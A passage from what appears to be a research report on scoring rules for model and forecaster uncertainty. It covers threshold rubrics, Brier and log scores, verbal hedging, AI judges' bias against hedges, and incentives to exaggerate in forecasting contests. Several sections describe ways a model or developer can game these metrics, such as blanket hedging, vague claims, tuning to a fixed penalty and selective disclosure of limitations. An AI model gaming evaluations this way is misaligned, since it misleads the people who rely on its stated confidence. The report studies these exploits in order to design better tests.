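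| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |

Each measure has a different leader. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, got 68% right and 22% wrong. If the penalty for each wrong answer were less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% right.

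News reports can confuse net score with hallucination rate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon led on net score, but Argon had the lower hallucination rate. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together would prevent this confusion and let readers apply their own penalty.

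### One penalty tests one threshold

The net score is much harder to exploit than the hallucination rate, but it measures only whether a model can tell which of its answers are more likely right than wrong. It doesn't distinguish an answer with a 51% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance.

For example, suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. On 50 of the questions, each model has a 95% chance of answering correctly, and on the other 50 it has a 60% chance. The first model can tell the two kinds of question apart and considers the stated penalty when deciding whether to answer. The second also considers the penalty but can't tell the questions apart, so it is 77.5% confident in every answer. The third can tell them apart but ignores the penalty and answers everything. Their expected scores are as follows.

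| Model | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the difference, follows the stakes | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Doesn't know the difference, follows the stakes | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| Knows the difference, ignores the stakes | 55 | 10 | −125 |

At a penalty of 1, all three models should answer every question, so they get the same score. A penalty of 3 separates the first model from the other two. Only the penalty of 9 separates the second from the third, which loses more than 200 points for its 22.5 expected errors.

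Varying the penalty also makes it harder to tune a model to the test. If the penalty is always 1, a developer can train the model to decline whenever its confidence is below 50%, and the model will do well without using the rubric. If the penalty changes from question to question, the model has to compare the threshold stated in the rubric with its chance of being right.

### From thresholds to proper scores

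Averaging the rule over all thresholds produces a proper score. Suppose a model gives an answer and states a confidence r. The designer then draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and applies the second version of the rule. If r is above t, the answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Otherwise the designer treats it as an abstention, which earns t.

The answer counts for all thresholds from 0 to r, and the abstentions from r to 1 contribute (1 − r²)/2 on average. The average score is therefore

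r + (1 − r²)/2 if the answer is right, and (1 − r²)/2 if it is wrong.

Doubling these and subtracting 1, which doesn't affect incentives, gives 1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one. This is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier score, the same reward that the MIT team used in RLCR. RLCR and an open rubric with a uniformly random threshold therefore reward the same behaviour, so deliberately answering wrong doesn't raise the expected score under such a rubric either.

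At each threshold t, the best policy is to answer if the true chance p exceeds t and to abstain otherwise. Stating r = p leads to the right decision at every threshold, so the average is proper. If a model's confidence is 0.7 but it states 0.9, its answer counts at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where abstaining would score higher. It loses 0.1 on average over that range, which covers a fifth of all thresholds, so it loses 0.02 overall. Doubling this gives 0.04, the Brier penalty for misstating confidence by 0.2.

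If the designer instead averages the first version of the rule, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer scores r and a wrong one scores r + ln(1 − r). This is the Brier-log hybrid that Tan and colleagues tested, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The two versions lead to the same decision at any single threshold, but when averaged over many thresholds, the first gives more weight to the high ones because its penalties grow without limit as t approaches 1.

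*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out Mark Schervish's 1989 result that every reasonably well-behaved proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of threshold rules, and that every such average is proper. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights them in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so mistakes at thresholds near 0 and 1 count most.

A designer can therefore choose the weights to match the decisions people will base on the answers. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that this choice determines which mistakes the score penalizes most, but that the score is strictly proper only if the weights cover the whole range of thresholds. A test that uses only 50%, 75% and 90% does not meet this condition. A model should make the same three decisions whether it is 55% or 74% sure, so the test can't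 detect a model that confuses those two levels of confidence. Three thresholds may still be enough if users only face decisions that require roughly those levels of confidence.

### Whether models follow the stated stakes

The argument for open rubrics depends on models responding to the penalty in the prompt, and test results so far are mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models abstained barely more often as the stated penalty rose, so their scores turned strongly negative at high penalties. Explicitly telling the models to base the decision on their own uncertainty made almost no difference. Scores improved when the researchers decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence.

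In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule on twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters each). One prompt used their wording alone. Another added a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the models' average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
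|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% left it unchanged or slightly lowered it. The models were about as cautious at 50%, where they should have answered many more questions. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure might wrongly conclude that they had become suitably cautious.

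Moon also checked whether models treated individual questions consistently across thresholds. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on the rubric should never decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a higher one. Under the original wording, models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst version. The stated threshold might change a model's confidence, which would explain some of these reversals, but it is hard to see why a higher threshold would make a model more confident.

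One possible explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. For the versions of OLMo 3, which relied heavily on the stated probability, this suggests that their difficulty was in applying the rule. Two of the other models relied on their own view of the answer about as much as on the stated probability, so their results are harder to interpret.

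These are small models, and the results may not carry over to the best ones. The four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds, though not enough. One of the larger models Moon tried, with 32 billion parameters, scored above zero at the 75% threshold, while none of the twelve small versions did. Moon also cites a 2026 test by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models responded to the threshold but misjudged it. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

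A designer can enforce the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be true, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and released only answers whose adjusted estimate was above the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, all twelve versions scored higher than they did with the "I abstain" line.

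But the adjustment depends on the questions used to fit it. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that covers both famous and obscure subjects, the models answered too many questions at the 75% threshold and scored below zero. An outside rule guarantees only the last of the three steps that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates: finding a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, turning it into accurate probabilities, and applying the threshold.

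Training a model to follow the threshold has also proved difficult. A model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, but when Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, it answered 17% of questions at an untrained threshold of 30% and 31% at 50%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, it answered over 93%. Training with four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5, which scored above zero at the untrained 75% threshold.

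An evaluator who uses open rubrics should therefore ask each question at several thresholds, in separate conversations, and publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each threshold. The evaluator should also report the number of reversals, since a model can't improve it just by abstaining at a steady rate, unless it declines or answers nearly the same questions every time. Repeating part of the test with a harmless change of wording, such as a request for brevity, will show whether the model's caution is robust.

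The evaluator also has to decide what counts as abstaining. Under the original wording, Moon's grader (another language model) counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these did not decline in their first sentence. For one model trained by reinforcement learning, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple search for refusal phrases in the first sentence counted 1%. Telling models exactly which words to use would remove this ambiguity, but it can also change how often they decline, as the "I abstain" line showed.

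## Grading uncertainty expressed in words

Forecasters and language models state most of their doubts in words, such as "possibly", "likely" or "I may be wrong". The simplest way to grade these phrases is to count them, on the theory that honest writers admit doubt more often. This count is easy to game, because a writer can add a caveat to every sentence without knowing which ones are doubtful.

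Blanket disclaimers like this are the crudest exploit. A subtler one is wording that fits any outcome. Someone who says that a government "could well" fall before June can take credit if it falls and point to the word "could" if it survives. Other claims are too vague to check, such as that a policy will have "significant effects". The hardest exploit to detect is selective disclosure, as when a developer lists a dozen harmless limitations of a model and leaves out the one that would change a customer's mind.

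Blanket disclaimers can defeat more careful measures too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without suitable doubt. If a benchmark only counted unhedged errors, a model could bring its hallucination rate to zero by hedging everything. Yona and colleagues recognise that uniform hedging gives users no information, and they want evaluators to measure how well a model's doubts separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

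### Do the hedges carry information?

Suppose a writer makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. If she hedges all of them, her readers learn nothing about which 20 are false. If she hedges only 30, and 15 of those are true, then 65 of the 70 unhedged claims are true.

| | Hedges all 100 | Hedges 30 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that carry a hedge | 100% | 75% |
| Hedged claims that are true | 80% | 50% |
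| Plain claims that are true | (none) | 93% |
| Brier score of a reader who knows these rates | 0.16 | 0.12 |

A measure that uses only the first row favours the blanket hedger. The last row shows how much selective hedging helps a reader who treats each rate as a probability. Selective hedging also helps readers decide which claims to act on. Suppose acting on a true claim gains 1 point and acting on a false one loses 9. Acting on all 100 claims would lose 100 points, so the blanket hedger's readers should act on none of them. The selective hedger's readers can gain 20 points by acting only on her 70 plain claims.

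These figures are unlikely to be due to luck. If she had placed her 30 hedges at random, she would have hedged about 6 of the 20 false claims, and only rarely more than 10.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, collected the data for such a test from five open-weight models. They asked each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without a key detail (for example, "Of which tribe was this chief?"), and recorded the hedges the models used unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The difference is real, but knowing which answers were hedged would improve a reader's Brier score by only about 3%, from 0.247 to 0.239, compared with 24% in the example above.

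The models also didn't hedge much more when they were guessing. Removing the key detail raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22% to 27%, which could be chance.

A writer can game this test by padding her text with obvious claims. If the selective hedger adds 100 plain claims that everybody knows are true, the accuracy of her plain claims rises from 93% to 97%, although she knows no more about the original 100. The tester should choose the questions, or at least check only claims that a reader could reasonably doubt.

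### Mapping phrases to probabilities

A designer can grade degrees of doubt by assigning a probability to each phrase and applying a proper scoring rule. The best-known fixed vocabulary of such phrases is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the standard for US intelligence analysis.

| Phrase | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 12.5% |
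| Unlikely | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 97% |

The grader must pick one number for each phrase in advance. Otherwise an analyst who says "likely" can claim to have meant 80% if the event happens and 55% if it does not. For an event with a 67.5% chance, this freedom improves the expected Brier score from 0.22 to 0.13.

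Scoring each phrase as the midpoint of its range rewards analysts for misusing the vocabulary. Under the Brier score, the phrase with the best expected score is the one whose midpoint is closest to the analyst's belief. An analyst who believes an event has a 79% chance should say "likely" according to the standard, but "very likely" has the better expected score, because 79% is closer to its midpoint of 87.5% than to the 67.5% midpoint of "likely".

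The threshold rules from the previous section solve this. The grader places a threshold at each boundary between two phrases (5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%), then treats a phrase as an answer at each threshold below its range and as an abstention at each one above. An abstention earns the threshold itself. "Likely" and "very likely" therefore differ only at the 80% threshold. If the analyst puts the probability at 79%, "likely" earns a certain 0.80 there and "very likely" earns 0.79 on average, so the analyst does best by following the standard.

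A fixed vocabulary makes it possible to grade analysts, but it does not ensure that readers understand them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities and what best estimate the writers had in mind. They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone answers 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

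| How the reader could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| By hovering over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link to the table opened it. Printing the range beside the phrase worked much better, although nearly one in five best estimates still fell outside the range.

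Writers have reasons to prefer words to numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites a study of Canadian analysts who worried about false precision and about managers using the numbers to evaluate their work, for example with Brier scores. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, note that probability words help people save face. However, the Canadian unit added numbers to its reports between 2004 and 2011, and Wintle and colleagues say its members got used to them.

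Language models have no official scale that assigns probabilities to words. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested a prompt that supplies one, with "likely" at 0.71 and "almost certain" at 0.92. Under ICD 203, 0.92 is only "very likely", so a grader who applied that table to a model using the prompt's scale would misjudge the model.

A grader could also learn what each phrase means from the model's own usage. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted it. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase. When they used GPT-5's averages to predict its confidence on new questions, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 within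 the same set and 0.26 on other sets, so a mapping that works for trivia may fail for medicine.

The phrases also differed little from one another. Most models ranked them similarly across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. For models like this, a grader may lose little by recording only whether a claim is hedged.

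Some measures compare a model's wording with its own confidence instead of with the truth. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a score based on the gap between how decisive an answer sounds and how confident the model is, averaged over levels of confidence. A perfect match scores 1, and the paper gives 0.5 as the score when wording and confidence are unrelated. A model that always sounds certain does get 0.5, but one that always sounds exactly half sure gets 0.75 if the gap is the absolute difference and confidence spreads evenly from 0 to 1. The evaluator should therefore compare each model's score with the score that the best constant level of doubt would get.

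This kind of measure also cannot detect consistent errors. A model that flatly states the same wrong answer every time matches its wording to its confidence perfectly. Training on the score could encourage this repetition, because the model controls how consistent its answers are.

### Measuring what readers believe and decide

Instead of using a table of phrases, a grader can show the text to readers, ask them for probabilities, and score those. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*.

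1. They sampled many paragraphs from the model on each topic. Another model summarised these into one paragraph, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared, and they trained Llama 2 to imitate the summaries.
2. They then had it write new paragraphs. A simulated reader used each paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer.
3. The reward was essentially the log of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

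In tests with human and simulated readers, the resulting forecasts were much better calibrated than those based on text from a version of Llama 2 trained only for factual accuracy, and they were about as accurate or better. Band and colleagues told the readers to ignore what they already knew, so that the scores would reflect the text.

This method penalises blanket disclaimers, because a reader who doubts everything cannot give the right answer a high probability. It also penalises vagueness, provided the questions are specific. Suppose the question is what year something happened, and the text says "2019 or 2020". A reader who splits her confidence evenly across the years given gets a log score of −0.69 if one of them is right. If the text instead says "between 2011 and 2020", she gets −2.30.

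The protection disappears when the grader checks only the claims the model includes. When Band and colleagues checked biographies claim by claim, one version of their model was surprisingly accurate. They attribute this to a larger share of imprecise claims. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland but described his profound impact on Formula 1 as "certain".

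In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) make each claim in an answer less specific until it is likely enough to be true. This can give users claims they can rely on. But the method's accuracy scores do not penalise generality, and by those scores a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on a hard set of questions. A developer could use the same technique to inflate a score, so an evaluator should report how specific the answers are as well as how often they are right.

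Readers may also disagree about what a phrase means. The average of the readers' Brier scores equals the score of their average reading plus the variance of their readings. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of best estimates was 13 percentage points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely", which would add about 0.02 and 0.04 to the average score. Averaging the scores therefore penalises ambiguous wording, and a writer can reduce the penalty by adding a number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents this disagreement by giving each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single value, although it uses language models to estimate the distributions.

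Graders also need to assign a confidence level to unhedged statements. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five readers took an unhedged sentence about where two people first met to express between 70% and 85% confidence. A grader who treated it as 100% would overstate the writer's confidence.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. A designer who cares about decisions should therefore observe them directly, as well as measuring beliefs. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) observed the decisions of people who could accept or reject an AI partner's messages. When the researchers hedged all the wrong messages and no others, acceptance of wrong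 messages fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct messages did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which messages were hedged, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct messages, and the effects were not statistically significant.

### Do raters and AI judges penalise hedging?

In many evaluations, people or language models rate whole answers. If these raters prefer a confident style, a developer can raise its score by removing honest doubts from the answers.

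*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that an answer's assertiveness distorted crowdworkers' judgments of whether it was factual. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded that human preference data and a reward model, which scores answers during training, both penalise doubt rather than reward certainty. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82. When confidence was stated as a number, however, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models preferred higher confidence whether the answer was good or bad.

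*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) isolated the effect of hedges by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. The AI judges had a reference answer and only had to say whether each answer was correct. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
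| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Human judges were correct about 87% of the time whether or not the answers contained hedges, but there were only nine judges, and they also had reference answers. In a separate comparison without a reference, Llama 3 70B chose a stronger model's answers over a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. This fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

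These judges are old, and newer ones lack some of their biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the position of an answer had almost no effect on five 2026 judges, although length, sentiment and appeals to authority still did. But recent reward models still penalise doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the correct answer began with the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

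Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes hedged from plain answers. The models then tended to prefer plain answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on the others.

Penalising vague language directly is riskier. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, treats phrases such as "possibly" and "A or B" as a way to game the reward, and cuts the reward when a caption contains more than a set number of them. This discourages blanket hedging, but it also penalises captions that honestly express uncertainty about many details.

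An evaluator can avoid rewarding either style by separating the two tasks. One judge, who sees the answer with the hedges removed, decides whether it is correct. The evaluator then scores the hedges against those verdicts. If that is impractical, the evaluator should at least add hedges to a sample of answers and count how many verdicts change. (Deliberate attempts to fool an automated grader need further safeguards.)

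### Openness in an organisation's report

An evaluator can apply the same test to a developer's report on its own model by separating the hedged claims in an earlier report from the plain ones and checking which turned out to be true. In many reports, the main obstacle is that the claims are too vague, such as "The model may sometimes give inaccurate information," which is true of every language model.

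A checkable version of a verbal claim names a test, a date and a range. For example, a developer could publish in January that an outside laboratory's test in March will find errors in 4% to 9% of the model's medical answers, with 90% confidence. The penalty can be the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, both in percentage points. If the range is honest, the result has a 5% chance of landing beyond each end. Moving one end outwards by a point then adds 1 to the penalty for width and removes, on average, 20 × 0.05 = 1 from the penalty for missing, so the developer gains nothing by stretching or shrinking the range. If the result is 11%, the range of 4–9% gets a penalty of 5 + 40 = 45. A safer range of 0–50% would contain the result but get a penalty of 50 for its width.

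Omissions are harder to find, because a reviewer who reads only the report sees only the doubts that the developer chose to mention. *ClaimDiff-RL* measured a similar problem with image captions. An AI judge found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had the image and a human-written description, and 0.44 when it had only the image. Before reading a model report, a reviewer should likewise use outside tests, known incidents and earlier reports to list the important questions. The reviewer should also ask about unpublished test runs, then weight each omission by how much it could change the conclusions.

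The 2026 report by Sadi and colleagues on five models is a useful case because they registered their predictions before scoring any answers.

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The error rate is at least 15 points higher on incomplete specialist questions than on complete general ones | 38 points higher |
| Every model fails specialist questions at least 10 points more often than general ones | 21 to 25 points |
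| A model that is wrong "still sounds sure of itself" | 75% of wrong answers had no hedge |
| Users who claim expertise get fewer safety caveats | No reduction |

The first two predictions could clearly have failed, and the report openly states that the last one did. The third has no threshold, and its result depends on what counts as sounding sure. The 75% figure includes a middle category that covers both ordinary statements and words such as "likely" and "generally". Only 2% of the wrong answers used assertive language such as "definitely". A reader could cite the 75% to confirm the prediction or the 2% to reject it. None of the predictions included a probability or a two-sided range, so they cannot show whether the researchers were calibrated.

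The report also lists nine departures from the registered plan, which vary widely in importance. One concerns four failed requests out of 1,000. In another, the researchers changed 247 of the 1,420 labels on factual answers after scoring, because the raters had marked requests for clarification as right or wrong answers. This change accounts for 238 of the 239 cases behind the finding that models asked for clarification on about a third of incomplete questions. If all of those replies had counted as errors, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%.

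The change seems reasonable, since a request for clarification is not a wrong answer. Sadi and colleagues also published the original label for every changed row, so readers can check each decision and recalculate the results. But the report states only that the registration came before the scoring, so readers can't rule out that someone read the models' answers before writing the predictions. A developer can remove that doubt by publishing its predictions with a timestamp before the first test run.

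## Ranking forecasters and awarding prizes

Proper scores reward honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score, but most contests reward rank. Netflix, for example, offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how users would rate films. Witkowski and colleagues point out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

Suppose two forecasters predict one event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival reports 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins only if the event does not happen, so she sees her chance of winning as 0.2. If she reports 0.95, she wins if the event happens, which raises that chance to 0.8. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825, but the prize depends only on whether she beats her rival.

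A forecaster who knows the true probability may still be unable to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.5 and three contestants report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The contestant who reports 0.5 cannot win, because one of the others is always closer to the outcome.

### Why competitors extremise

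Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler modelled forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about beating a rival in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports r, and her rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome. If the event happens, she wins when the rival's report is below hers, which has probability r. If it does not, she wins with probability 1 − r. Her overall chance is

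pr + (1 − p)(1 − r),

which is a straight line in r. If p is above one half, she does best by reporting 1. Competing for rank has turned the Brier score into the unsquared distance, the improper score from the start of this report.

If her payment is one minus her Brier score plus a bonus b for winning, her best report is p + b(2p − 1)/2, up to a maximum of 1. If her belief p is 0.7, her best report is 0.75 with a bonus of 0.25 and 0.9 with a bonus of 1.

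More contestants make the incentive stronger. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which everyone has the same belief. If 100 forecasters all believe an event has a probability of 0.8, one stable result is that 80 of them report 1 and 20 report 0. Each then has a 1% chance of the prize, since 0.8/80 = 0.2/20 = 0.01. Anyone who honestly reports 0.8 has no chance. The winner's forecast reveals almost nothing about the probability, although an observer who sees all 100 forecasts can recover it.

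This result holds only if the number of contestants exceeds one divided by the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes. That means more than 32 contestants for five coin flips and more than a million for 20. The result therefore describes a short contest with many entrants better than it describes a year-long tournament.

Extremising does not always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the simple average of competitive forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, because averaging tends to pull forecasts too far towards the middle. But better methods of combining forecasts already correct for this and can use honest reports.

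### The 2017 basketball contest

Andrew Landgraf, the contest winner who modelled his rivals' entries, was a statistician at the research organisation Battelle. Kaggle, a company that runs data science competitions, asked entrants for a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams in the US college basketball tournament. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports more than 440 competitors. Each could submit two sets of forecasts, and the top five won prizes.

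Landgraf trained a model of his rivals' entries on data from 2015, then simulated those entries and the tournament 10,000 times to choose his own. In an interview quoted by the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that his honest forecasts would have had a 15% chance of winning a prize, compared with 25% for the optimised entries.

These figures come from his own simulations, and the second covers two entries, so some of the gain may come from having an extra chance. His win could easily have been luck, so it does not prove that the strategy worked. The case does show that a skilled contestant thought the incentive was large enough to justify modelling the whole field.

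The contest also had fewer effective questions than it seemed. Sixty-eight teams make 2,278 possible pairings, but their knockout tournament has only 67 games, so most of the contestants' forecasts were never tested.

### Why a clear leader moderates

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that asking many questions does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, although many organisers assume it does. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the rivals know nothing and honestly report 0.5.

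Suppose each event has a likely outcome with probability 0.9, and only the leader knows which outcome that is, so her rivals report 0.5. Call it a surprise when the other outcome occurs. If the leader reports 0.9, she beats her rivals as long as surprises make up less than 30% of events, which is halfway between the 10% chance she gives a surprise and the 50% chance they give it. If she reports 0.7, the limit rises to 40%. Moderating her forecast worsens her expected score, but it lets her stay ahead when there are more surprises than expected.

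Monroe and colleagues show that with at least 32 events, shifting every forecast by 0.2 in this way is better than any strategy that keeps the root-mean-square difference between her forecasts and her beliefs within 0.04, provided her rivals are about as honest as that. Whatever happens, the shift never gives her a lower chance of winning than such a strategy, and it sometimes gives her a higher one. Adding more events therefore doesn't remove the incentive to shift.

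The gain from moderating forecasts can be tiny, however. With 32 events, a leader who reports honestly loses about once in 1,200 contests, and one who moderates her forecasts loses about once in 180,000. A leader with a smaller advantage has more to gain. If she faces a single rival over 20 events, and the likely outcome of each has a probability of 0.7, she wins 83% of the time by reporting honestly, counting ties as half a win. If she reports 0.51 instead, she wins 95% of the time, because she then wins whenever the unlikely outcome occurs in fewer than half of the events. The organiser picks the right winner more often, but learns almost nothing from her forecasts.

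The proof shows that the contestants will not all settle on nearly honest reports, but it does not show what they will do instead. In very short contests, the leader may also report a more extreme probability than she believes. Monroe and colleagues find that with one event and one ignorant rival, she should report 1 when she believes 0.9, while the rival picks 0 or 1 at random. She then wins 70% of the time.

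Two forecasters stay roughly honest if each is quite uncertain about how their scores will compare and neither is too far ahead. In the proof, this roughly means that each expects a 20% to 80% chance of winning. A small change in either score then changes the chance of winning almost in proportion, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. The largest possible misreport shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events.

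But more events make differences in skill more visible, so the weaker forecaster eventually drops out of contention and the conditions no longer hold. The proof also does not cover three or more contestants. Monroe and colleagues expect a group of good forecasters to keep extremising, because each has to beat the best score among all the others. The researchers suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who don't know that they are far ahead or behind have less reason to misreport.

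### How seldom the best forecaster wins

Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large contest is often not among the best forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants forecast 100 questions with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's forecasts were too high or too low, at random on each question, by a fixed amount. This amount ranged evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst.

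The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won, even though the more accurate forecaster usually did better in one-on-one comparisons. Someone with an error of 0.10 beat someone with an error of 0.15 about three times in four.

The best forecasters all give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score, and together they have about the same chance of winning as one of them would alone. Less accurate contestants differ from one another, and in a large field some of them will, by luck, err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

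The effect is easiest to calculate when every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster then has a total penalty of exactly 25 over 100 questions. A contestant with an error of e has an expected total of 25 + 100e², with a standard deviation of 10e. Aldous expects the winning total among 300 contestants to be around 23. The perfect forecaster cannot reach that total, and the contestants with the best chance of reaching it have errors of about 0.14, which ranks them about 140th in accuracy.

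The paradox weakens when nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous let the errors range from 0.15 to 0.45, more accurate contestants won more often, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. He assumed that contestants err independently, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes, which makes lucky outliers less likely. He also notes that the most successful forecasters in a US government-funded tournament stayed accurate in later years, so their results were not just luck.

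Asking more questions makes a worse forecaster less likely to beat a better one. For MacKay's forecaster who is always off by 0.1, the chance of beating a perfect forecaster falls from 16% over 100 questions to 2% over 400. An organiser who wants to hire the winner should therefore test the top finishers again on new questions and judge them only on the second set.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

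Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine a contest's winner, honest reporting can't always be strictly better than every alternative. With one event and the rivals' reports fixed, a report wins always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Because there are only four possibilities, at least two of any five different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of those two loses nothing by submitting the other. The same argument applies to more events, because the number of possibilities is still finite while the number of possible reports is infinite.

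Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average score of the other forecasters),

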